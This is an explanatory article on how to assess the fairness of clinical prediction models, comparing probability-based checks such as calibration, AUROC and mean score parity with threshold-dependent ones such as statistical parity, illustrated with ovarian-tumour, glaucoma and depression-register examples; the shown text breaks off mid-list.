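# Checking the fairness of clinical risk scores: on the estimated probabilities or after a decision threshold

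## Risk scores, decision thresholds and two ways to check fairness

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a disease now, and a prognostic model estimates the probability that they will have some health outcome within a stated period. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting research on such models, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures among the well-known ones. Doctors mostly use these models to help decide, for instance, whether to refer someone for further tests or start a treatment. Some models are short regression equations and others are large machine-learning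 systems, but they all return a number from 0 to 1, which is the patient's risk score.

A model can work well for patients on average but badly for some groups. Collins and colleagues define a fair model as one that does not discriminate against people based on attributes such as age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, or socioeconomic status. This definition does not specify what to calculate. A hospital could compare the risk scores of two groups directly, or it could choose a decision threshold, use it to sort patients in both groups into high and low risk, and compare the results. The same model can pass one check and fail the other, so whoever runs a check needs a reason for choosing it, which could be how the clinic uses the score.

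### From a probability to a recommendation

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use one model, ADNEX, throughout. ADNEX estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and researchers later tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. A surgeon who knows a woman's score has to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one. A decision threshold turns the score into a recommendation. If the score is at or above the threshold, the woman is flagged as high risk and the recommendation is advanced surgery. If it is below, the recommendation is conservative surgery. A group's flag rate is the share of its patients who are flagged.

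The usual threshold for ADNEX is as low as 10% because withholding advanced surgery from a woman with a malignant tumour is considered much worse than giving it to a woman with a benign one. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman whose tumour is malignant, and H the harm to a woman whose tumour is benign. For a woman with risk p, the expected gain from advanced surgery is pB − (1 − p)H. The right threshold is the value of p at which this gain is zero, which is where p/(1 − p) = H/B. A threshold of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9, so a surgeon who adopts it treats the benefit as nine times the harm and accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

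Other surgeons weigh the two mistakes differently. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds for ADNEX, from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). The choice also depends on patients' preferences and the health system's resources. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a threshold needs a medical justification, and they reject the common practice of choosing the cut-off that optimises some statistic. A popular choice is the Youden index, which is the share of sick patients the model flags plus the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag, minus one. Maximising it assumes that the two shares matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine, and implicitly treats the proportion of patients who have the disease as the right threshold.

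Moving the threshold from 10% to 30% does not change the model or any woman's score, but it changes which operation women with scores between 10% and 30% get.

### Errors, calibration and ranking

With a threshold in place, every patient falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Imagine a clinic with 200 women, 80 of them with a malignant tumour, and a threshold of 10%:

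| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 76 true positives | 36 false positives |
| Not flagged (risk below 10%) | 4 false negatives | 84 true negatives |

A true positive is a woman with cancer who is recommended advanced surgery, and a false negative is a woman with cancer who is recommended conservative surgery. A false positive is a woman with a benign tumour who is recommended advanced surgery, and so would have a bigger operation than she needs. A true negative is a woman with a benign tumour who is recommended conservative surgery.

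The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 36 of 120, or 30%. A threshold-dependent fairness measure compares such rates between groups. Equal opportunity, for example, holds when the groups have the same true-positive rate, so a woman with cancer is equally likely to be flagged whichever group she is in.

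Base rates complicate such comparisons, because even when two groups have the same error rates, a flag is weaker evidence of cancer in the group where cancer is rarer. Suppose a second group of 200 women contains only 20 with cancer, and the model has the same error rates there as in the first group. It flags 19 of the 20 women with cancer and 54 of the 180 without. In the first group, 68% of the flagged women have cancer (76 of 112), compared with 26% in the second (19 of 73).

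Calibration and AUROC need no threshold. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten women with a score of 10% will turn out to have cancer. The crudest check compares the mean score with the actual cancer rate. If the mean score in the imagined clinic were 30%, the model would predict 60 cancers where there were 80, so its scores would be too low overall. Calibration within groups means that the agreement holds at each level of risk in each group, so that a score of 10% corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of cancer for both older and younger women.

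AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination in the statistical sense of telling patients apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the test on 894 women. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Two groups can therefore have equal AUROCs even when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong in one or both.

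### Informing with a score or supporting a decision

Several researchers say that which of these quantities a hospital should compare depends on what the user of the model sees. *Navigating Fairness in AI-based Prediction Models* (Van der Meijden, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the choice of measure to the intended use. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) quotes that paper's names for two such uses, "informing with a risk score" and "decision support with a classification".

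When a risk score is used to inform, the surgeon reads that a woman's risk is 12%, discusses it with her and decides without a fixed cut-off. When it is used for decision support, somebody has set the cut-off beforehand, and the surgeon receives a category or a recommendation, such as referral to a cancer centre. If two women have risks of 9% and 11%, a surgeon who sees the scores has nearly the same information about both, while a surgeon who sees only the output of a 10% threshold receives opposite recommendations for them.

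Whether clinicians share a cut-off affects how to check fairness, because flag rates and true-positive rates depend on the cut-off. If clinicians each apply their own, anywhere from 5% to 40%, a true-positive rate calculated at 10% describes a practice that few of them follow. But they all receive the probability, and one can check whether it is equally accurate for different groups. When the cut-off is fixed, the recommendation is what reaches the patient, and a gap between two groups' scores affects recommendations only where it puts people on different sides of the cut-off.

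*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) deals with the same issue in credit scoring, where lenders turn an estimated probability into an approval or a refusal. A fairness check on the approvals assesses the model together with the lender's decision rule, which may depend on market conditions or on how much risk the lender will accept. Changing the cut-off can therefore make a model look more or less fair even if the scores stay the same. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* argues that formal research tends to apply fairness criteria to the prediction model as though each prediction led to one particular decision, which is not true in many realistic cases.

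Dependence on the cut-off is a defect in a check of whether the model is fair, but much less clearly so in a check of whether patients are treated fairly. If a hospital acts at a 10% cut-off, the model and the cut-off together determine what happens to its patients, so a check of the model alone leaves out part of how they are treated.

The review by van der Meijden and colleagues covers 27 definitions of fairness from recent literature. They assess how each relates to the model's intended use, the type of decision the model influences, and principles of distributive justice (theories of how a society should share benefits and burdens). They judge four kinds of group measure most relevant to medicine: clinical utility (whether decisions made with the model do more good than harm), AUROC, calibration and statistical parity (equal flag rates). Two use cases show that different measures can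 apply depending on the intended use and the ethical framework, so the choice of measure matters. They do not show how often a developer would choose wrongly, or how much a wrong choice would harm patients.

The review is also a chapter of van der Meijden's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care* (2025), which discusses why so many of the 27 definitions fit medicine badly. Van der Meijden notes that many of them are incompatible with one another, and borrows the term "non-polar" for most medical decisions. A loan applicant wants a favourable score whatever the true risk of default, but a patient usually wants an accurate one, since an overestimate can lead to needless surgery and an underestimate to a missed cancer. Van der Meijden therefore argues that most fairness measures are irrelevant to medicine, because a group with lower scores is not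 worse off if its risk really is lower. The thesis makes an exception for the allocation of scarce resources to marginalised groups.

The advice in the general discussion is to compare discrimination, calibration and clinical utility between groups. It does not mention statistical parity, which creates some tension with the preprint's list of four. The two lists are easiest to reconcile if equal flag rates matter mainly when a flag brings something most patients would want, such as a place on a support programme, and matter little when it brings an operation that only the sick should have.

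### Sixty-three measures and three questions

Matos and colleagues set out to catalogue the fairness measures that researchers have proposed or used for clinical prediction models, and to judge when each is justified. They searched five databases for work in English published between January 2014 and October 2024 and screened 820 records. Nineteen reports qualified, and they found 23 more through reference lists. The 42 papers contained 63 distinct measures, only 19 made explicitly for health care. Twenty of the papers came from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and eight from applied ethics. The catalogue may well have gaps, because the search terms did not include "bias", "parity" or "disparity", which the reviewers thought too ambiguous, and more than half of the papers came from reference lists. It also excludes causal notions of fairness, which require predictions about what would have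 happened had a patient belonged to another group.

Matos and colleagues sort fairness measures first by whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted as a reference. They give prostate biopsy as an example of an outcome that can. A biopsy reliably establishes whether a man has cancer and how aggressive it is, so it makes sense to compare how well a model predicts biopsy results in different groups. Measures that make this comparison are outcome-based. Van der Meijden gives infection after surgery as an example of an outcome that can't be trusted. A model is trained on diagnosed infections. If doctors underdiagnose infections in some group, the model's predictions can closely match that group's records while underestimating its true risk, and an outcome-based measure would not detect the error.

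The alternative is an outcome-free measure, which compares only the model's outputs between groups and so cannot inherit errors from the records. But where base rates truly differ, even a model that classified every patient correctly would fail this test, because it would flag the groups at different rates.

The next choice is whether to assess the estimated probability or the class assigned after applying a threshold. Matos and colleagues connect this choice with the two intended uses. Among the measures that don't use outcomes, mean score parity (equal average scores) uses the probabilities, while statistical parity depends on the threshold.

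The last choice, which applies only to outcome-based measures, is which aspect of performance to compare. For probabilities, the options are discrimination, calibration, and overall measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For classifications, the options are partial measures, which use only part of the confusion matrix, as equal opportunity does; summary measures of the whole matrix, such as accuracy; and measures of clinical utility.

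| Type of measure | Number found | Made for health care |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-free, probability-based | 8 | 3 |
| Outcome-free, threshold-dependent | 7 | 0 |
| Outcome-based, probability-based: discrimination | 12 | 5 |
| Outcome-based, probability-based: calibration | 5 | 1 |
| Outcome-based, probability-based: overall | 5 | 0 |
| Outcome-based, threshold-dependent: partial | 18 | 6 |
| Outcome-based, threshold-dependent: summary | 7 | 3 |
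| Outcome-based, threshold-dependent: clinical utility | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 19 |

Thirty measures are probability-based and thirty-three are threshold-dependent. The only measure of clinical utility is subgroup net benefit, which subtracts a model's false positives in a group, weighted according to the threshold, from its true positives in that group.

A gap between groups on any of these measures still needs interpreting. Matos and colleagues note that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups may have very different clinical implications from AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, although both gaps are 0.10. They favor a minimum acceptable performance for every group over equality regardless of the consequences. They add that studies rarely give confidence intervals for fairness measures, even though some of the groups are small.

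They mainly criticise the field for its "over-reliance on threshold-dependent metrics", which they attribute partly to these measures being easier to compute. Researchers often choose the threshold arbitrarily, and a result at one threshold may not hold at another. Two studies they cite as examples of measures in use illustrate the problem. Yang and colleagues built models of death and readmission for intensive-care patients, and found higher false-positive rates among patients who were older, Black or women, among other groups. They set the threshold at 0.5 for demonstration. By the reasoning about odds above, 0.5 is right only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as a missed case. Davis and colleagues tracked models of surgical complications among US veterans over ten years, and found that the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients widened for pneumonia. Their thresholds maximised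 the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged), which is equivalent to maximising the Youden index. Neither study's thresholds came from a clinical decision, so even if both disparities are real, it is hard to know what they would mean for patients.

A more technical objection is that classification measures can be improper, meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities can score better on average than one with the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues found this to be true of all the classification measures they examined, at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the base rate. For example, doubling every patient's score can raise the true-positive rate but never lower it. A developer could therefore close a gap in true-positive rates between two groups by inflating one group's scores, even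 though this would make the model worse.

The counts give the complaint little support. The split of 33 to 30 is nearly even, and a catalogue of distinct measures does not show how often researchers use each one. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively assess practical applications. The case against thresholds has to rest on the arguments about arbitrariness and improper measures. These are good arguments, but they are weaker against a threshold that has a clinical justification.

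The reviewers grade each measure as recommended under some condition, usable with caution, or inadvisable, and only three get the top grade. One is equality of AUROC, provided that a calibration measure accompanies it. The other two, which both require a decision threshold, are subgroup net benefit and conditional statistical parity (equal flag rates after allowing for legitimate factors such as other illnesses). In an earlier version of the review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) called decision thresholds subjective and arbitrary and wanted researchers to prioritize probability-based measures when validating a model. The published version no longer lists that item among the gaps in the field, though both versions call for measures that connect fairness to clinical utility.

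## Equal average scores and equal flag rates: a worked example and a glaucoma model

Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, define two outcome-free measures, mean score parity and statistical parity, in work on risk scores for health insurance and mobile-phone loans. Let S be a person's risk score. Mean score parity holds between groups A and B when

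E[S | A] = E[S | B],

where E[S | A] is the average score in group A. Statistical parity holds at a decision threshold t when

P(S ≥ t | A) = P(S ≥ t | B),

where P(S ≥ t | A) is group A's flag rate. The names can mislead. Coston and colleagues note that one earlier paper uses "statistical parity" for equal average scores and another uses it for equal flag rates, so anyone who reads that a model satisfies statistical parity has to check which formula the writer had in mind.

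With more than two groups, researchers often report the highest flag rate minus the lowest. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on a model that detects glaucoma from images and text, uses this formula under the name demographic parity difference.

### How flag rates add up to an average score

Take a patient with a score of 0.25. Any threshold from 0 to 0.25 flags this patient and any higher threshold does not, so a quarter of all possible thresholds flag them. The same is true of every other score: it equals the share of thresholds that would flag the patient. Averaging over all the patients in a group gives

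E[S] = ∫₀¹ P(S ≥ t) dt.

A group's mean score is therefore its flag rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Subtracting group B's mean from group A's gives

E[S | A] − E[S | B] = ∫₀¹ [P(S ≥ t | A) − P(S ≥ t | B)] dt.

The gap in mean scores between groups A and B equals the gap in their flag rates averaged over all thresholds, where a gap is positive if A has the higher flag rate and negative if B does. Positive and negative gaps can cancel, so two groups with equal means may have very different flag rates at the threshold a clinic uses. The average also gives every threshold the same weight, including a threshold of 90% that no clinic would adopt. Equal flag rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal mean scores, because the flag rates can still differ at other thresholds.

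### Two groups with the same average

Imagine two groups of 100 patients and a model whose scores are calibrated within each group.

| Group | Score | Patients | Expected number with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| A | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| B | 60% | 10 | 6 |

Both groups have a mean score of 15% and a base rate of 15%. The AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.70 in group A and 0.68 in group B. A hospital that compared mean scores, calibration and AUROC would find almost no difference between the groups.

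Now suppose that the hospital flags everyone with a risk of 20% or more.

| At a 20% threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 50% | 10% |
| True-positive rate | 83% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 5% |
| Share of flagged patients with the outcome | 25% | 60% |

Group A's flag rate is five times group B's. Patients with the outcome are twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and patients without it are about nine times as likely.

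It would be natural to conclude that the model favours flagging group A, but that is true only for some thresholds. At 8%, the model flags everyone in group B and half of group A. At 30%, it flags nobody in group A and 10% of group B. The full list shows how the gaps cancel:

| Threshold | Flag rate, A | Flag rate, B | Gap (A − B), in points | Gap × width of the range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
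| Up to 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 5%, up to 10% | 50% | 100% | −50 | −2.5 |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | 50% | 10% | +40 | +6.0 |
| Above 25%, up to 60% | 0% | 10% | −10 | −3.5 |
| Above 60% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to the gap in mean scores, which is zero. The flag rates are also sensitive to small changes. Raising the threshold from 25% to 26% lowers group A's flag rate from 50% to zero. Real scores are less concentrated on a few values, but *AdapFair* (2024), a paper on keeping models fair as data change, also points out that a small adjustment can reclassify many people whose scores lie close to the threshold and upset a balance between groups.

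One way to stop the gaps from cancelling is to ignore their signs. The average absolute gap in flag rates is 2.5 + 6.0 + 3.5 = 12 percentage points. Statisticians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. We can also calculate it by ranking each group from lowest to highest score and pairing patients of the same rank. The lowest 50 pairs differ by 5 points (5% against 10%), the next 40 by 15 points (25% against 10%) and the top 10 by 35 points (25% against 60%). The average difference is again 12 points, which is how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The distance is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions of scores.

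*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) uses this distance to pursue what it calls strong demographic parity, where the score is statistically independent of the group, so flag rates are equal at every threshold. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls equality of the whole distribution a strong notion of fairness and equality of the means a weak one. The strong notion implies the weak one, but groups A and B show that two groups can have equal means and different distributions.

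### Whether group B has a complaint

The hospital can make a good case for its 20% threshold. The threshold applies to both groups and the scores are calibrated, so patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome and receive the same recommendation. The flag rates differ because group A has many patients slightly above the threshold, while group B has a few far above it. To raise group B's flag rate to 50%, the hospital would have to flag 40 patients with a 10% risk, which it considers too low to justify the intervention.

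The defence depends on 10% being the best possible estimate for those 90 patients, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Perhaps 80 of them have a risk of 5% and the other ten a risk of 50%, but the model lacks a test result that would separate them. A score of 10% for all 90 would still be calibrated, because nine of them have the outcome either way. A model that used the missing test would also flag the ten higher-risk patients. Group B's flag rate would rise to 20%, its true-positive rate from 40% to 73% and its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

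Its mean score would stay at 15%. Comparing means therefore cannot reveal that a model has too little information about one group, and in this example the original AUROCs didn't reveal it either. The gap in flag rates gives the hospital a reason to check what information it has about group B, but it doesn't prove that anything is missing, since the gap would be the same if 10% were the correct risk for all 90 patients.

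### Equal flag rates with unequal averages

Groups C and D also have 100 patients each. In group C, 80 patients have a score of 5% and 20 have a score of 30%. In group D, 80 have a score of 15% and 20 have a score of 40%. A 20% threshold flags 20 patients in each group, so statistical parity holds exactly. It also holds at any other threshold above 15% and up to 30%. But the mean score is 10% in group C and 20% in group D.

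If these scores are calibrated, group D has twice as many patients with the outcome as group C. Because the model flags both groups at the same rate, it misses more of these patients in group D (12 of 20) than in group C (4 of 10).

For calibrated scores, the gap in means has a simple explanation. Among patients with a score of r, a share r have the outcome. Adding this up over all the scores in a group, the expected number of patients with the outcome equals the sum of the scores, so the mean score equals the base rate. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a patient who has the outcome,

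E[S | A] = E[P(Y = 1 | S, A) | A] = P(Y = 1 | A).

When scores are calibrated within groups, mean score parity holds if and only if the base rates are equal. A hospital that compares mean scores from such a model learns whether illness rates differ between its patient groups, but learns nothing more about the model.

When two groups have different base rates, calibrated scores can give them the same flag rate at one threshold, as with groups C and D, but not at every threshold. Equal flag rates at every threshold would force the groups' mean scores to be equal, and a calibrated group's mean score equals its base rate. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, a study of how companies allocate resources using model scores, write that demographic parity and calibration are incompatible unless the groups have the same base rate. This is true if parity is required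 at every threshold, but not if it is required at only one.

Coston and colleagues applied both measures to real data. They used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which is representative of the US population, to predict whether a person's annual health spending would be above the national median of $1,272. They compared Black and White men and women, using a flagging threshold of 0.5, and tested every model on people with incomes above the national median. For a model trained on people in this higher-income group, the largest gap between groups was 19.4 points in mean scores and 27.7 points in flag rates. For a model trained on lower-income people, the largest gap was slightly smaller in mean scores, at 18.9 points, but larger in flag rates, at 30.2 points. The second model is therefore fairer by mean scores and the first by flag rates, although the differences are small and Coston and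 colleagues give no confidence intervals. Otherwise, the two gaps rose and fell together across the six models they tried, so a disagreement as large as the one between groups A and B may be unusual in practice.

In the survey data, closing the gap also made the scores less accurate. The share of people with high spending was 35.4 points higher among White women than among Black men. Calibrated scores would have had the same gap in their means, and even the model with the 19.4-point gap was well below that. One of Coston and colleagues' methods cut the largest gap in mean scores to 1.4 points. Because the base rates were 35 points apart, the average score of at least one of those two groups must have been wrong by about 17 points. The AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.708. An insurer might still defend the method if it thought that spending reflected access to care more than need, but people who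 wanted to know their own chance of high spending would be worse informed.

### Allowing for legitimate differences

Conditional statistical parity compares flag rates only among patients who are alike in some legitimate factor L:

P(S ≥ t | A, L = l) = P(S ≥ t | B, L = l) for every value l.

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have diabetes, and a model flags half of the patients with diabetes and a tenth of those without it, regardless of sex. It flags 26 men (20 with diabetes and six without) and 18 women (ten with and eight without). Statistical parity fails because the flag rates differ by eight percentage points, but conditional statistical parity holds because the whole gap comes from the difference in diabetes prevalence.

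Matos and colleagues recommend this measure only when they expect no interaction between the legitimate factor and the protected attribute. If diabetes raised the risk of the outcome much more in women than in men, a good model should flag women with diabetes more often than men with diabetes, and it would score worse on this measure as a result. They also see the measure as a way to find problems with a model. In their example of prostate biopsy, known risk factors should explain any difference in flag rates between groups of men. If these factors do not, the developers may have overlooked a risk factor, or their data collection may have selected different kinds of men from each group.

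The result depends heavily on what goes into L. If L is empty, the measure is ordinary statistical parity. If L contains every predictor in the model, and group membership isn't one of them, patients who match on L all have the same score, so the model always satisfies the measure. Somebody has to decide which factors are legitimate, and a recorded diagnosis can be a poor choice if one group has less chance of getting diagnosed. Each added factor also divides the patients into smaller sets, which limits how many factors L can include in practice. Matos and colleagues find that researchers have no consistent way to apply the measure when it involves several categories. They nevertheless prefer it to plain statistical parity, partly because it fits European Union non-discrimination law, under which it matters whether a difference in treatment has a justification in context.

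### Parity over the thresholds in use

A hospital that has no single threshold could require equal flag rates at every threshold, but this is a strict requirement. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) argues that exact fairness is almost never achievable when a model's usefulness also counts, and proposes an approximate version of strong demographic parity. De Vos and colleagues instead relax the requirement by excluding thresholds that nobody would use.

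They start from *Retiring ΔDP* (2023), which shows that the usual gap in flag rates is an unreliable test of demographic parity and offers two replacements that compare whole distributions of scores. One is the area between the two density curves, which plot how common each score is. The other is the area between the two cumulative curves, which plot the share of each group at or below each score, and this area is the 1-Wasserstein distance again. De Vos and colleagues think both are too strict for allocating resources. A company that offers discounts to customers who seem likely to leave will contact only those with high scores, and its budget determines how high. A difference between men and women among customers with low scores affects nobody's discount. So they count only the area above the lowest threshold τ that the company might use:

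∫_τ¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt,

where F_A(t) is the share of group A with a score of t or less. Of the two areas, they prefer this one because it takes account of how far apart the mismatched scores are. If one group has more people at 85% and the other has more at 90%, few thresholds fall between them. If the scores are 75% and 90%, more thresholds do.

Clinical thresholds have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the same calculation works with both. If every clinician chose a threshold between 16% and 30% for groups C and D, the groups would have equal flag rates at every threshold in use, even though their mean scores differ by ten points. If clinicians' thresholds for groups A and B ranged from 5% to 40%, like the reasonable thresholds for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the average absolute gap in flag rates over that range would be 29 points. The average gap over all thresholds is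 12 points, and the two groups' mean scores are equal.

De Vos and colleagues also build the idea into training, by minimising a weighted sum of prediction error and a penalty for differences between the groups' highest scores. They tested this on two datasets about customers who leave a company and one about income, with sex as the protected attribute. In one of the customer datasets, they changed some of the recorded outcomes for one sex to create extra bias. Penalising differences in only the high scores gave a better compromise between accuracy and parity than penalising differences across the whole distribution, especially when the added bias was large and the threshold was high. With little added bias, the two penalties gave similar results.

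The comparison favours their method to some extent, since they measured accuracy and parity only above the threshold, the region the method targets. They acknowledge that the match between the training penalty and one of the test measures may explain part of the advantage. None of the data are clinical, and training a clinical model this way would have a drawback that matters little in a discount campaign. A company needs to know which customers to contact, whereas a patient may want to know whether their risk is 25% or 35%, and a penalty that pulls the groups' scores together can make those estimates wrong. Using the restricted area only to check a finished model avoids that problem, because the check does not change the scores.

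### A model that predicts glaucoma surgery

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and some patients eventually need surgery to lower the pressure in the eye. *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (Ravindranath, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes models developed to predict which patients would need it. The data came from the health records of 39,090 patients at seven US academic eye centres, of whom 6,682 (17.1%) had surgery. The patients' average age was 70, and 54.5% were women, 62.3% were White, 22.1% were Black and 4.7% were Hispanic.

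Ravindranath and colleagues tried three ways of handling sex, race and ethnicity: leaving them out of the model, including them as predictors, and training a separate model for each group. The other predictors included diagnoses, medications, eye pressure and sharpness of vision. They trained the models on 27,999 patients from five centres, then tested them on 3,499 others in an internal test and on 1,550 and 2,542 patients in two external tests.

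Matos and colleagues use this study as their example of statistical parity in practice, with surgery within 12 months as the outcome. The gap between the sexes was 0.134 for the model that excluded the sensitive attributes and 0.038 for the model that included them. Among 100 men and 100 women, the numbers flagged would differ by about 13 without the attributes and about four with them. If these figures come from the internal test, chance could plausibly shift each gap by at most about three percentage points, so the difference between the models looks real, but the smaller gap could be close to zero.

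One possible reason that adding sex to a model would narrow the gap in flag rates between men and women is that another predictor has a different meaning for each. Suppose that women visit eye clinics more often than men with equally severe disease. A model without sex might assign a higher risk to anyone who visits often, and so overestimate women's risk. Including sex can correct this, and the gap in flag rates would then shrink because the scores had become more accurate.

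But a smaller gap can also mean less accurate scores, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which happened. Matos and colleagues describe the models without the sensitive attributes as less fair, which assumes that men and women should have equal flag rates. Suppose that 24% of the men and 11% of the women went on to have surgery, which would fit the overall rate of about 17%. A model that flagged exactly those patients would have a gap of 0.13, almost the same as the model they call less fair. To know which model served patients better, one would need the surgery rate for each sex and a check of calibration within each sex. The surgery rates would also need careful interpretation, because they record who received an operation, which may differ from who needed one.

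Ravindranath and colleagues' main fairness measure was equalised odds, which requires groups to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. By this measure, too, leaving out the sensitive attributes made the models less fair in the internal test, although it improved the AUROC, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. In the two external tests, however, the models that included the attributes had the better AUROCs (0.73 to 0.81 in one and 0.67 to 0.70 in the other), and their fairness varied by sex and race. Ravindranath and colleagues conclude that a hospital should check a model's fairness on the population where it will be used. A gap of 0.038 in one set of patients is therefore weak evidence about the gap in any other set.

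### When equal flag rates are a sensible aim

*What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, reports that researchers seldom use statistical parity in health applications because base rates often differ between groups. For example, multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, and requiring a model to flag both sexes at the same rate could stop it from learning this difference and make its predictions worse for everyone. Statistical parity may be more widely used than this suggests, however. Another review, *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), found that parity-based measures made up 30.8% of the uses of group fairness measures in clinical studies. Performance measures, such as true-positive rates, made up 67.6%, and only nine assessments included calibration.

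Gao and colleagues do see a role for statistical parity where the concern is that a model disproportionately classifies some groups as high risk. Their example is a study that predicted in-hospital death and length of stay for heart-failure patients. The rate of high-risk classifications differed across racial and ethnic groups, particularly in models that left out social determinants of health (the social and economic conditions of patients' lives). Adding this information reduced the gaps without reducing overall accuracy. That result is consistent with the original gaps having come from missing information, as in the version of group B where ten high-risk patients were hidden among the rest. The gap in flag rates was a useful reason to investigate, and the accuracy results gave some assurance that adding the information had not simply forced the rates together.

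It also matters what a flag leads to. *Proactive Decision Support for Glaucoma Treatment*, a separate study that predicted surgery up to three years ahead, suggests that such predictions could help clinicians decide which patients need closer monitoring and make better use of limited clinic time. Most patients would accept closer monitoring, so a group that receives few flags may be losing out. But extra appointments help patients whose glaucoma is getting worse the most. If worsening is more common in one group, giving each group an equal share of the appointments would take some away from people who need them.

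Matos and colleagues attach conditions to all three measures:

| Measure | Guidance | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score parity | Use with caution | No difference in risk between the groups |
| Statistical parity | Use with caution | The flag rate matters for how the model is used, the groups do not differ in risk, and the threshold is appropriate |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | No expected interaction between the legitimate factor and the protected attribute |

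For mean score parity, "no difference in risk" can mean that the groups have equal base rates. If a hospital knows from a reliable outside source that two groups have the same rate of a disease, and a model gives them different average scores, the model must be miscalibrated for at least one of them. The hospital can discover this even if its own records of who was ill are incomplete. Matos and colleagues' main reservations are that a mean is a crude summary and that the measure has no defined way to express its uncertainty.

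Statistical parity requires more than equal base rates. Groups A and B have equal base rates and calibrated scores, but a 20% threshold flags 50% of group A and 10% of group B. Equal flag rates can be expected only if the same share of each group has a risk above the threshold, which base rates alone cannot establish. For the glaucoma models, showing that men and women need surgery equally often would not be enough. An evaluator would also need to know whether the risk is concentrated in a few patients of one sex and spread more evenly among the other.

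## Depression risk from national registers: judging a score apart from any decision

Danish registers record who is diagnosed with major depressive disorder (depression), so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with actual diagnoses in each group without choosing a threshold. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues made this comparison in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). Their model estimates the probability that someone will have the diagnosis in a given year from demographic facts alone, such as age, gender, income, education, civil status, immigrant background, region and number of house moves. The intended use was hypothetical. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The blind use of AI in healthcare can lead to invisible discrimination* (2023), the researchers played the part of a start-up offering Danish municipalities a tool for prioritising limited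 health funds.

The data cover people aged 15 or over from 2000 to 2018. Petersen and colleagues took everyone a doctor diagnosed with depression in a given year and drew an equal number of people without a diagnosis that year. The sample had about 480,000 people. They used about 240,000 to train the model and 160,000 to test it.

Because half of the sample had depression, the scores are much higher than risks in the general population. If 2% of the population received a diagnosis each year, a score of 50% in this sample would correspond to a risk of 2%, and a score of 80% to a risk of about 7.5%. The conversion is the same for every group, so a score that is calibrated within groups in the sample stays calibrated after conversion, although the sizes of any calibration errors change.

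### Equal epistemic value

Petersen and colleagues argue that a risk score, considered apart from any decision, has one aim, to predict people's true risks, and is therefore fair if it does this about equally well in every group. They call a score's usefulness for predicting true risks its epistemic value. To check whether epistemic value is similar across groups, they compare the score's calibration and its discriminative ability, which they usually measure by AUROC.

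A score needs both discrimination and calibration. AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are right. Calibration alone is also insufficient, because a model that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between members of the same group.

They give four reasons for not starting from classifications:

- The threshold may be unknown when researchers test the model, or it may change later.
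- A measure computed on classifications assumes something about the costs of different mistakes, which nobody may have settled yet.
- Separating the model from the decision makes it easier to find where an unfairness comes from.
- There may be no formal decision rule, for instance when a doctor reads the score and then uses judgement.

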